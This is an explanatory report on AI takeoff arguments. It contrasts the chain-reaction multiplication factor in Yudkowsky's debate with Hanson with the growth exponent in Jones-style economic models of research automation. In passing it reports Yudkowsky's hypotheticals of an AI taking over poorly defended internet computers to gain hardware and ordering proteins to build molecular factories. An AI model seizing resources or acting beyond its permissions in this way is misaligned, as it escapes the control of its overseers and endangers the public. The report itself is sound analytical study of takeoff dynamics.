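# Two meanings of criticality in AI takeoff arguments: the multiplication factor and the growth exponent

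## Two kinds of growth that are both called critical

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over the work of building better AI systems, so that each improvement helps to produce the next. The classic statement of the idea is I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would be left far behind.

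Good's argument depends on repetition, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out he left implicit. The first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. In this feedback loop, AI capability raises the productivity of AI research, which raises AI capability again. A round is one passage through the loop, from an improvement to the further improvement it makes possible.

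Good did not estimate how much better each machine would be than its predecessor, or how long each design would take. He came closest to a number in a remark about cost. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person was not worth building, because it is easier to produce human brains in the ordinary way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine at all, it was fairly probable that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. That is a guess about the cost of the first machine and doesn't bear on how quickly later ones would follow. Elsewhere in the paper he imagined a machine that "gradually" improves itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment, which seems slower than an explosion. So Good's argument has no growth law, meaning a rule for how fast a quantity grows given its current size.

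Later writers have used two different numbers to define criticality. Some use a multiplication factor, as *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) does, with the first nuclear pile of 1942 as its illustration. Others use an exponent from economists' models of research. Both numbers have a critical value of one in the ordinary mathematical sense that behaviour differs in kind above and below it. Writers can therefore easily say that AI research "goes critical" above one without specifying which number they mean, even though the change in behaviour is quite different for each.

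### The multiplication factor

Suppose a process runs in rounds, and N(n) is the number of units in round n. The units could be neutrons, infections or improvements to an AI system. The multiplication factor k is how many units the next round contains for each unit in this one:

N(n+1) = k × N(n)

Suppose we start with 100 units. If k is 0.5, the following rounds contain 50, 25 and 12.5 units, and the seventh contains less than one. If k is 1, every round contains 100 units. If k is 2, the rounds contain 200, 400 and 800 units, and the tenth contains 102,400.

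In AI research, an improvement, unlike a neutron, can stay in use after it has led to another, so the running total matters too. If k is 0.5, the first 100 improvements lead to a further 100 before the loop runs out, and the total approaches 200. If k is 0.9, the total approaches 1,000. A loop below the threshold can therefore multiply the value of outside work several times over, but it cannot keep going once that work stops. If k is exactly 1, each round adds another 100 improvements, and the total grows linearly.

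To get from rounds to dates one needs the generation time T, which is how long one round takes. By time t the process has completed t/T rounds. If k and T stay fixed, then

N(t) = N(0) × k^(t/T)

and for k above one the doubling time is T × ln 2 / ln k, where ln is the natural logarithm. The size of N does not appear in that expression. Going from 100 units to 200 takes as long as going from a million to two million, and this fixed doubling time is what defines exponential growth. A savings account at a constant interest rate behaves in the same way.

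The formula also shows that the speed of growth depends on the length of a round as well as on k, so a process with a lower k can grow faster. A process with k = 2 and a round that lasts a year doubles once a year. A process with k = 1.01 needs about 70 rounds to double, but if each round lasts a day, it doubles in ten weeks, which is roughly five times as fast.

### The growth exponent

The other equation has no rounds in it. Let A be the capability or efficiency of AI systems, treated as a quantity that changes continuously, and write dA/dt for the rate at which it rises. Then

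dA/dt = cA^p

Here c is a positive constant that sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* has the same equation with k for c and r for p. That k is a rate constant and is unrelated to the multiplication factor.

The exponent p determines how much a doubling of capability speeds up further progress. At p = 1, twice the capability brings twice as much progress per year, so the percentage growth rate stays the same. At p = 2, it brings four times as much, so the percentage doubles. At p = 0.5, it brings only about 1.4 times as much, so the percentage falls. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate, cA^(p−1). The threshold is at p = 1 because this rate is constant there, rises with A when p is above 1, and falls as A grows when p is below 1.

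With c = 1 and a starting value A(0) = 1, the solutions are short:

- For p = 0.5, A(t) = (1 + t/2)^2. Capability reaches 4 at time 2 and 36 at time 10. Growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- For p = 1, A(t) = e^t, which is exponential growth. Capability reaches about 7.4 at time 2 and about 22,000 at time 10.
- For p = 2, A(t) = 1/(1 − t). Capability reaches 2 at time 0.5, 4 at time 0.75 and 8 at time 0.875.

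In the last case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings happen before time 1. This is called a finite-time blow-up, because the quantity passes every finite level before a fixed date. The curve is a hyperbola, and growth under this equation is usually called "hyperbolic growth" for any p above one.

The blow-up date comes from adding up waiting times. When capability stands at A, a small further gain dA takes a time of dA/(cA^p). Summing these times from A(0) upwards without limit gives the time needed to reach infinity. For p above one the waiting times shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite:

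t* = 1 / (c(p − 1)A(0)^(p−1))

With the same starting values, the blow-up date t* is 1 at p = 2 and 10 at p = 1.1. When p is 1 or less, the sum grows without limit, so there is no blow-up date.

Growth with an exponent only slightly above one looks exponential for quite a while. At p = 1.1, capability after one unit of time is 2.87, against 2.72 for the pure exponential. By time 5, the figures are about 1,000 and 148. By time 9, one unit before the blow-up, they are ten billion and about 8,100.

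Because this equation raises A to a fixed power, any growth faster than exponential blows up, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date. Other equations allow growth that is faster than any exponential but doesn't blow up.

### The two thresholds side by side

All six cases below start from 1, with T = 1 and c = 1.

| Number | Solution | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Doubling time | Behaviour |
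|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 0.5^t | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | none | dies out |
| k = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none | constant |
| k = 2 | 2^t | 2 | 4 | 8 | fixed at 1 | exponential growth |
| p = 0.5 | (1 + t/2)^2 | 2.25 | 4 | 6.25 | lengthens | growth slower than exponential |
| p = 1 | e^t | 2.72 | 7.39 | 20.1 | fixed at 0.69 | exponential growth |
| p = 2 | 1/(1 − t) | blow-up | – | – | halves with each doubling | hyperbolic growth |

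A process grows only if k is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. The threshold for p is also 1, but growth is already exponential at that point and becomes faster than exponential above it.

Evidence that k exceeds one is evidence only that the process will keep growing. Even a constant k of 1,000 gives a fixed, though very short, doubling time, and so belongs with p = 1. Evidence that p is below one does not imply that progress will eventually stop. In the table, the p = 0.5 row rises for ever and equals the k = 2 row at time 2. But a p below one does rule out self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate of AI capability rises as capability rises, with human labour, compute (the computing power available for research) and other outside inputs fixed.

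### What a blow-up in a model means

Mathematicians call a point where a solution goes to infinity a singularity. Futurists have borrowed the word for various turning points in the history of technology, sometimes with mystical overtones. In a growth model it means only that the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date the curve approaches ever more steeply but never crosses.

No actual quantity becomes infinite, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects AI capability to. People usually expect the equation to stop matching reality before t*, perhaps because capability nears a practical or physical limit that the equation leaves out. Exponential models have the same weakness. Many processes that look exponential turn out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve, but people don't reject exponential models for that reason.

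A model with a blow-up can still be accurate below the ceiling. Suppose that capability in the p = 2 example cannot exceed 1,000 times its starting level. The hyperbola reaches that level at time 0.999, so it could be nearly right over a thousandfold range of capability and wrong only about the final thousandth of a time unit. The exponential with p = 1 reaches the same level at about time 6.9. If the hyperbola is the better description up to the ceiling, the difference matters a great deal to anyone living through it, even though capability never becomes infinite.

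But the equation can also fail long before growth reaches any ceiling. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted nearly 2,000 years of world population estimates to a curve that ran to infinity at about 13 November 2026, a date that has now arrived (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). They reasoned that people, unlike most organisms, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow at a higher percentage rate. Their equation differs from the exponential one only by an extra factor that raises the growth rate as the population rises (lecture slides from RPI, a technical university in New York State). In this report's notation, their fit put p at about 2.01.

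The exact day was a joke. The population specialist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that it was von Foerster's birthday. The published margin of error was five and a half years either way. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite and was using the equation to illustrate a point.

According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the curve came closer to the true figures during the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections did, and the real population began to fall behind it only around 1993. After that the gap widened fast. For 2020 the fitted curve gives about 27 billion people, but the actual number was just under 8 billion. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

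The curve had thus begun to fail when the world population was roughly five and a half billion, some 33 years before its blow-up date, even though it had closely fit two millennia of data. So t* is best read as the last date by which the model must have failed. The model may fail just before then or decades earlier, depending on how long the mechanism behind the exponent keeps working, and the formula for t* contains no information about that.

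An exponent above one also doesn't guarantee fast growth soon. With p = 2 and c = 0.01 per year, a quantity that starts at 1 takes 50 years to double and becomes infinite after 100. A process with k = 2 and a generation time of one month never becomes infinite, but it grows 4,096-fold in a year. So to evaluate an argument that AI progress will take off once some number passes one, readers need to know whether the conclusion depends on k or p, and how fast growth would be given the generation time or c.

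## The chain-reaction view: self-improvement takes off when the factor passes one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, based his case for a sudden takeoff on the multiplication factor. He developed the argument in late 2008 while debating the economist Robin Hanson on a blog they shared, and the posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). If an AI system finds a way to become better at AI research, and this gain lets it find, on average, more than one further gain of about the same size, the process sustains itself.

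Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) separates cascades from cycles. In a cascade, one development leads to a different one. For example, farming made trade regular, regular trade led to debt records, and debt records led to writing. In a cycle, the output of a process becomes its input and the same step repeats. Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear pile to show that cycles can cause sudden change, even though their regularity makes this seem unlikely.

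### The Chicago pile

The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built the pile from graphite and lumps of uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape from the pile, and some split other uranium atoms. The factor k is the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. Each extra layer raised k, because a neutron had more uranium to pass through before it could escape. Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, lowered k.

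Uranium also emits a few neutrons spontaneously, so the pile had an outside source even when k was below one. If the source adds S neutrons in each round, then

N(n+1) = k × N(n) + S

and for k below one the level settles at

N = S / (1 − k)

where the source exactly replaces what the chain loses. That is 10 times S at k = 0.9, 100 times S at k = 0.99 and about 1,700 times S at k = 0.9994.

Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, recorded how the neutron level rose as the team added layers to the pile. Neutrons near the centre made a piece of indium foil radioactive, and the foil gave 470 counts a minute at layer 36, 4,400 at layer 51 and 12,400 at layer 54. By comparing the readings with the size of the pile, Fermi could work out that the neutron level would no longer settle once the pile reached about layer 56. The team built one layer beyond that, with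 cadmium in place to hold k below one.

On 2 December 1942 the team withdrew all the control rods except one. At 10:37 in the morning Fermi ordered the last rod about halfway out and pointed to the spot on the graph where the trace would level off, which it did a few minutes later. The team pulled the rod out in further steps, and each time the neutron level rose and settled again. Late in the morning an automatic rod slammed into the pile and stopped the experiment, and the team went to lunch. According to OSTI's *cp 1 critical*, a history from the US Department of Energy, the team had set the rod's trigger level too low during a safety check.

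At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the trace would not level off. It climbed for 28 minutes, until the team put a rod back in. Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential* gives the time as 3:53. With all the cadmium rods out, the multiplication factor k was about 1.0006.

Yudkowsky says that the neutron level doubled every two minutes, which would make it about 16,000 times higher after 28 minutes. Fermi's report describes a doubling roughly every minute, but then gives a "relaxation time" of about two minutes. If he meant the time to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72), the doubling time was about 80 seconds and his two figures roughly agree. The comparison that follows uses Yudkowsky's two minutes, but either figure would give much the same result.

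### Prompt and delayed neutrons

The reaction was slow because it depended on delayed neutrons. Most neutrons are prompt, meaning that they come out during the fission itself. By Yudkowsky's figures, about 0.6 per cent are delayed, released later as short-lived fragments of the atom break down. The pile's k for prompt neutrons alone was 1.0006 × 0.994, or 0.9946. Every chain of prompt neutrons died out, and the reaction kept going only because delayed neutrons started new chains. Yudkowsky writes that if k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

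The difference follows from the doubling formula in the previous section. At k = 1.0006, doubling takes ln 2 / ln 1.0006 ≈ 1,156 rounds, however long each round lasts.

| Case | k | Rounds per doubling | Doubling time | Average round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pile as it ran | 1.0006 | 1,156 | 2 minutes | about 0.1 seconds |
| The same k with prompt neutrons only | 1.0006 | 1,156 | 0.1 seconds | about 0.00009 seconds |

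The factor is the same in both rows, and the second process is 1,200 times as fast only because T is different. More than 99 per cent of the neutrons arrive almost at once, so for the average round to last a tenth of a second, the delayed ones must arrive something like ten or twenty seconds late. A small share of slow steps can determine the speed of a whole chain reaction if the chain can't continue without them.

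A further rise of only 0.6 per cent in k would have removed that protection and cut the doubling time from two minutes to a tenth of a second. At k = 1.0066 the prompt neutrons alone supply a factor of 1.0006, so the chain no longer has to wait for the delayed ones. Growth becomes self-sustaining when total k passes one, but it becomes violent only past the point where prompt neutrons can sustain the chain by themselves, which physicists call "prompt criticality".

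The terms "critical" and "supercritical" are used in two ways, which can hide how slowly a supercritical reaction may grow. Nuclear engineers call a pile critical when k is exactly one and supercritical when k is any higher, so Fermi's slow, half-watt reaction was supercritical. Yudkowsky in 2013 used "critical" for a k slightly above one and "supercritical" for a prompt k far above it. The United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* gives a doubling time of about four hours for a pile that is supercritical in the engineers' sense, with one rod a centimetre out from the critical position.

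### From neutrons to improvements

Yudkowsky's main point in 2008 was that a tiny difference in k can produce a different kind of outcome. He compared 0.9994 with 1.0006. If there are 1,000 neutrons at the start and no outside source, the lower factor leaves about two after 10,000 rounds, while the higher one gives about 400,000. Someone who had watched 56 layers go up and expected the 57th to behave much the same would have been badly wrong.

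He then applied the same test to software. An optimising compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster, and it can also be run on its own code. Suppose the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster, which gives it time to find a few more speed-ups on the next pass. On generous assumptions, the second version is 24 per cent faster than the original, the third is 24.8 per cent faster, and later versions approach a limit of 25 per cent. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2, and the formula used for the pile below the threshold gives the limit as 20 / (1 − 0.2) = 25.

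EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, came closer to a closed loop. It could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used for finding new rules, and it became champion at a war game called Traveller. But it too stopped making progress, even with Lenat pruning its rules. Yudkowsky argued that it stopped because its changes did not lead to enough further changes. On this view, a loop below the threshold should fail in just that way, so the failure of past self-improving programs is not evidence for or against a takeoff.

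Yudkowsky suggested that a sudden increase in hardware could push such a loop over the threshold. He imagined an AI that is improving itself so slowly that the changes it has already identified would take another fifty years. It then rents a great deal of computing power, or takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. Each later improvement to its code now runs on all of that hardware, so it produces more research than before and is more likely to lead to further improvements. More hardware would then raise k, as more uranium did, but only if it increases the number of gains that each gain leads to. If it only lets the AI get through the same gains sooner, it shortens T and leaves k unchanged, and a loop with k below one still fizzles, but sooner.

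In a comment to Hanson, Yudkowsky said that the curve for a self-improving AI would be either flat, below some threshold, or "FOOM" above it, which was the debate's word for extremely rapid self-improvement. The pile doesn't support so sharp a division, since its reaction took minutes or hours to double after crossing the threshold. Yudkowsky separately argued that people can keep up with only a narrow range of speeds, and he saw no reason for an AI's growth to fall within it. One reader replied that there is a reason at the start, because people will do the work of improving the AI, possibly for years, and it will keep needing them to build its parts. That disagreement is about T, so the existence of a threshold in k can't settle it.

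Yudkowsky also acknowledged limits to the comparison. A pile repeats the same event, but nobody can apply the same improvement twice to the same line of code. Discoveries differ so much that it is hard to find a common unit for counting them. He thought one might still take a broad enough view to ask about an AI's average factor. In the 2013 paper he added that "No argument by analogy is intended" and that uranium was just a simple process to start with. He noted that an AI might work around an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks don't try to push a control rod back out. Fermi also understood uranium well enough to calculate the threshold, but no one understands cognitive algorithms that well.

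Some readers of the 2008 post used this last difference to argue against Yudkowsky. One thought that Hanson was in Fermi's position, with a well-tested body of theory and a definite forecast, while Yudkowsky was offering only general warnings that models can fail. Another reader replied that Hanson's theory was a rough line through a few historical events and nothing like Fermi's physics, but agreed that Yudkowsky hadn't yet produced a mathematical model of his own.

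### The size of successive gains

The lack of a common unit matters because counting improvements can mislead. Suppose every improvement leads to two more, each 40 per cent as large. The number of improvements doubles each round, but their combined effect shrinks by a fifth. So k has to be based on the total size of the gains in each round.

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the claim as a proportionality thesis, which Yudkowsky quotes from a 2012 paper. It holds that, among systems of a certain class, any increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If a 10-point gain in the designer's intelligence yields a 10-point gain in the machine it builds, and the ratio stays the same, the gains never shrink. If it yields only a 9-point gain, and the ratio stays at 0.9, the gains add up to no more than 100 points, however many generations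 follow.

So the thesis is that each gain leads to another of the same size, which corresponds to a k of one. Intelligence then grows linearly from one generation to the next if the gains are equal in points, and exponentially if they are equal in percentage terms. In both cases the thesis doesn't specify how long a generation takes, and it assumes a scale of intelligence on which equal steps are meaningful.

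### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

The 2013 paper sets out three positions on the size of k, each with an argument and a story to go with it.

**The fizzle** has k below one. The argument is that most interesting tasks in computer science take exponentially more computing power for a steady gain in performance, and that researchers soon use up the easy discoveries. The return on work is then only the logarithm of the work. With base-10 logarithms, a million units of work return 6, and adding those 6 to the original million raises the return by about three millionths of a unit. In the story, engineers can build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies achieve only slightly more than one copy and aren't worth their cost, so life goes on much as before.

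In the **combustion** scenario, the multiplication factor k is slightly above one. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. Intelligent agents in the world economy already reinvest their discoveries, and the economy has grown about exponentially, which Yudkowsky reads as a k just over one. On this view, moving intelligence from brains to computers gives no reason to expect anything different, and no single AI would matter much beside seven billion people. Growth speeds up gradually as AI labour gets cheaper, perhaps until the economy's doubling time is between a month and a year.

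**The explosion** scenario has a prompt k well above one. Yudkowsky's argument for it starts from human evolution. If better minds took exponentially more effort to produce, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it didn't. He calls his own summary of this evidence "incredibly oversimplified". He adds that people have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could improve itself in this way. In the scenario, the AI first rewrites its software or gets more hardware, then orders custom proteins from laboratories and builds molecular factories.

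The evolutionary argument, if it holds, counts against steeply diminishing returns and so against the fizzle. It doesn't distinguish combustion from explosion. That distinction depends on whether the feedback is "prompt", by which Yudkowsky means that the AI can reinvest its gains on short timescales, without waiting for new chip factories. His own story includes a delay, since even the quick protein laboratories he mentions take up to 72 hours to deliver. He says the three positions lie on a spectrum that compresses several independent dimensions. One of those dimensions is the length of a round.

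### Hanson's objection

Hanson accepted that improvements lead to further improvements, but he objected that the loop runs through a whole economy. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools in private, using each version to build the next, until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

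Hanson concluded that a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of builders and users. *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article he wrote for IEEE Spectrum earlier in 2008, applies this to whole economies, which should improve most smoothly of all because they have the most interacting parts. In *Two draft papers*, an earlier mailing-list message, he compared an AI with a single person. Sharing ideas inside one head is already far easier than sharing them between people, yet most innovation comes from ideas that people share. He argued that an AI's advantage in internal sharing would therefore have to be enormous to outweigh the rest of the world.

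In terms of k, the objection is about where to draw the boundary. Suppose one improvement leads to 1.02 others worldwide, and a single project does a thousandth of the world's research. If the follow-up work is spread evenly, the project's own factor is about 0.001, because nearly all the follow-up happens elsewhere. The project resembles a few uranium bricks on a table, from which almost every neutron escapes. Growth can then sustain itself worldwide without any one AI pulling far ahead of the others. The objection therefore answers a claim about a sudden local takeoff, but it doesn't rule out a self-sustaining process across all AI developers.

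Yudkowsky replied that Hanson treated minds as black boxes, roughly human but cheaper and more numerous. Adding researchers is a poor guide to the effect of improving the researcher. Ten thousand people working for a year cannot do what a hundred can do in a century, and four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, although a human brain has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's. Engelbart's computer mouse helped a little with designing better mice but didn't design them, so k stayed below one. The result might have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

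Hanson answered that any model simple enough for forecasting has to leave out detail, and that economists had spent decades testing theirs. He also doubted that the power to rewrite oneself brings the wisdom to do it well. Yudkowsky asked what may be the central question, which is how much of the AI problem comes down to large insights and how much is unavoidable "nitty-gritty". One project could hold enough of the loop to have a k above one by itself if a few insights account for most of the progress, but probably not if progress needs thousands of small fixes from many users.

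Even if Yudkowsky is right about all of this, a k above one is only a condition for sustained growth, and he also forecast that the growth would be fast. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him defining "fast" as weeks or hours, as opposed to years or decades. If k = 1.1, a thousandfold increase takes about 72 rounds, so each round can last at most about 2.3 hours if the increase is to happen within a week. If each round lasts a month, the same increase takes six years. If k = 2, it takes only ten rounds, and each could last nearly 17 hours and still fit within a week. Growth would be faster than exponential only if k rose or the rounds got shorter along the way.

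## The growth-economics view: progress accelerates when returns exceed one

Hanson had told Yudkowsky that economists spent decades testing their models of growth. Those models are where the growth exponent p comes from, and recent work on AI mostly starts from one equation by the economist Charles Jones. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, was correcting earlier models in which a larger research effort brought a permanently higher growth rate. The record of the industrialised economies didn't fit that prediction, so he changed the equation for new ideas:

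dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra simultaneous effort speeds research. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's results and have to coordinate, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, a lab needs four times the staff to go twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly further ideas get harder to find, or "fishing out". Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

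growth rate = δL^λ / A^β

If the number of human researchers stays fixed, the growth rate falls as A rises. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent. The growth exponent for a fixed workforce is p = 1 − β, which is below one for any positive β.

Steady growth therefore needs a growing workforce. If L grows at n per cent a year, the growth rate of A settles at (λ/β) × n per cent, where the top and bottom of the fraction rise equally fast. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a research workforce growing at 4 per cent a year supports technological growth of 4.8 per cent. This is why Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on population growth.

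The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. It also determines the long-run effect of a single lasting increase in research effort. If r is 1.2 and the workforce doubles permanently, technology eventually reaches 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times the level it would have reached otherwise.

### When AI supplies the research labour

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out the substitution that recent models use. Let A stand for the computational efficiency of AI, meaning how much research labour each unit of compute yields, and let C be the compute available. Then

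L = CA

because doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, δC^λ is a constant c, and the equation becomes dA/dt = cA^p with p = 1 + λ − β. With human researchers, the exponent was 1 − β, but automation adds λ because better AI now also means more researchers.

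The notation is a trap here, because the r in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is p, while most of the other work on AI research uses r for λ/β. The two quantities cross one together, since each exceeds one exactly when λ exceeds β. They are linked by

p = 1 + β(r − 1)

so away from the threshold they can be far apart. An r of 2 means p = 1.5 if β is 0.5, but only p = 1.1 if β is 0.1. Someone who knows r alone can tell whether progress accelerates but not how sharply.

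The growth rate is now δC^λ A^(λ−β), so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The table uses three values of λ and an assumed time of six months for the first doubling of A.

| λ | β | r | p | Growth rate after each doubling of A | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | rises by 7% | 3.7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | unchanged | 5 years |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | falls by 7% | 7 years |

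The model reaches infinity after about seven and a half years in the first row and never does in the last. Yet over the first ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, the accelerating case is less than twice as fast as the slowing one.

The equation L = CA rests on two assumptions. The first is that all the compute goes to research, so every gain in efficiency adds research labour. The second is that A measures efficiency. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the model therefore describes a labour explosion and not strictly an intelligence explosion, because the number of researchers grows while their ability stays the same. The model may understate what could happen, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter and would presumably do so where that was more effective.

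### The case for a software intelligence explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson base an argument about AI on these returns in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask whether better software alone could make progress go faster and faster, which they call a software intelligence explosion. Sceptics often say that chip factories would hold back an intelligence explosion, so Eth and Davidson assume that the stock of computer hardware freezes on the day AI systems can do all the work of AI research and development. Software here means everything except the hardware: training methods, data, model design, and the "scaffolding" of ordinary programs that gives a model tools or lets it work in several steps.

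Their argument begins with a jump in the number of researchers. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. They estimated that this would probably mean hundreds of thousands of copies in 2025 and many millions within a few years. The jump could be smaller at first, because if an early system has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Still, they expected the doubling time of AI efficiency to drop from about six months to perhaps one or two months.

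That is a one-off gain in speed. Whether progress then accelerates depends on r, which they explain with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, because the easy ideas are gone. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. The number of researchers doubles each time, but the number of papers needed triples, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

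If the number of papers needed rises by only half each time, from two to three to four and a half, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. Each takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so the whole infinite series takes eight months. In the case between these two, the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time, so every doubling of efficiency takes two months and growth is exponential.

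Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Because extra researchers in the toy model don't reduce each other's productivity, λ is 1 and r is 1/β. The slowing case has r = 0.63 and p = 0.41, and the accelerating case has r = 1.71 and p = 1.41. The definition also covers improvements that make AI more capable, not just more efficient. Such an improvement counts as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's intellectual output as doubling its efficiency would.

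All this assumes that r stays roughly constant while software improves many times over. Eth and Davidson's evidence for a stable relationship is mostly indirect. In many industries, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and for transistors and solar panels this has held over several orders of magnitude. Economic growth in the twentieth century also stayed fairly steady while the number of researchers grew exponentially, as Jones's equation predicts. Eth and Davidson consider the assumption of a roughly constant r one of the more likely sources of an error that would overturn their analysis.

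They do not think r can stay above one forever. At the physical limit of what fixed hardware can do, further research achieves nothing and r is zero. Their argument only requires the first fully automated AI researchers to arrive well before software reaches that limit. They see no particular reason why the limit would be just above human ability, since humans were just the first animals clever enough to do science. On this reasoning, early automation makes an explosion more likely, because r has had less time to fall.

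The first of two remaining practical obstacles is that past software progress happened while compute was growing, and researchers may have needed the extra compute for their experiments. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms make each experiment need less compute, so fixed hardware can run more of them. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of the compute. A large supply of AI labour could choose and check experiments more carefully, or move to work such as scaffolding that needs few large runs. Eth and Davidson concede that these workarounds may take time, and that diminishing returns could be steeper when researchers aren't moving to larger scales of hardware. After allowing for this, they estimate that r is about 0.5 to 2, so it could be below or above the threshold of one.

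The second obstacle is that training a new model can take months. They reply that some improvements don't need a new model, and that developers can spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. But for the doublings to keep getting shorter without limit, the training runs they depend on would also have to shrink towards zero, and the equation for dA/dt leaves out that condition because it has no generation time.

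A different doubt concerns λ. In Jones's equation, extra researchers may be inefficient, but enough of them can produce any speed of progress. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, and some of those steps must wait for others. In his model, the scarcer of two things limits research: the available effort, and the technology for dividing up that effort and combining the results.

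If this second technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly but still faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it can support only exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. So Trammell thinks an r above one is necessary but not sufficient for a software explosion. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge, but he thinks this raises the ceiling once without removing it. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

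### Two kinds of explosion in a whole economy

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, first released as a working paper in 2017) distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, growth rates increase without bound but remain finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. The paper notes that people who predict a date for "the singularity" don't always mean the same type.

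Their Type I example automates the production of goods and leaves research alone. Output is then technology times capital, AK, because machines do all the work and labour drops out. If people invest a share s of output and technology improves at a steady rate g, output grows (wear and tear aside) at a rate of

g + sA

Technology grows only exponentially here, but the growth rate of output now depends on the level of technology. If g is 2 per cent a year, the second term doubles every 35 years. Output eventually exceeds any exponential, but it does not become infinite at any finite date.

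To get a Type II explosion, they automate research. Capital K replaces the researchers, so that dA/dt = KA^φ, where φ measures how far existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. If capital simply kept pace with technology, this would become

dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

which is the power equation again, with p = 1 + φ and a blow-up whenever φ is positive. In fact people have to build the capital out of each year's output, and it lags behind. Aghion and colleagues show that the blow-up survives the lag, because the growth rate of technology still rises at least as fast as A^(φ/2), and that is fast enough.

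They also find that if tasks can substitute for one another fairly easily, automating only half of production and half of research can be enough for a Type II explosion, given suitable returns to ideas. Jones has since marked one step in the proof of this result as wrong and credited Trammell with a correct version.

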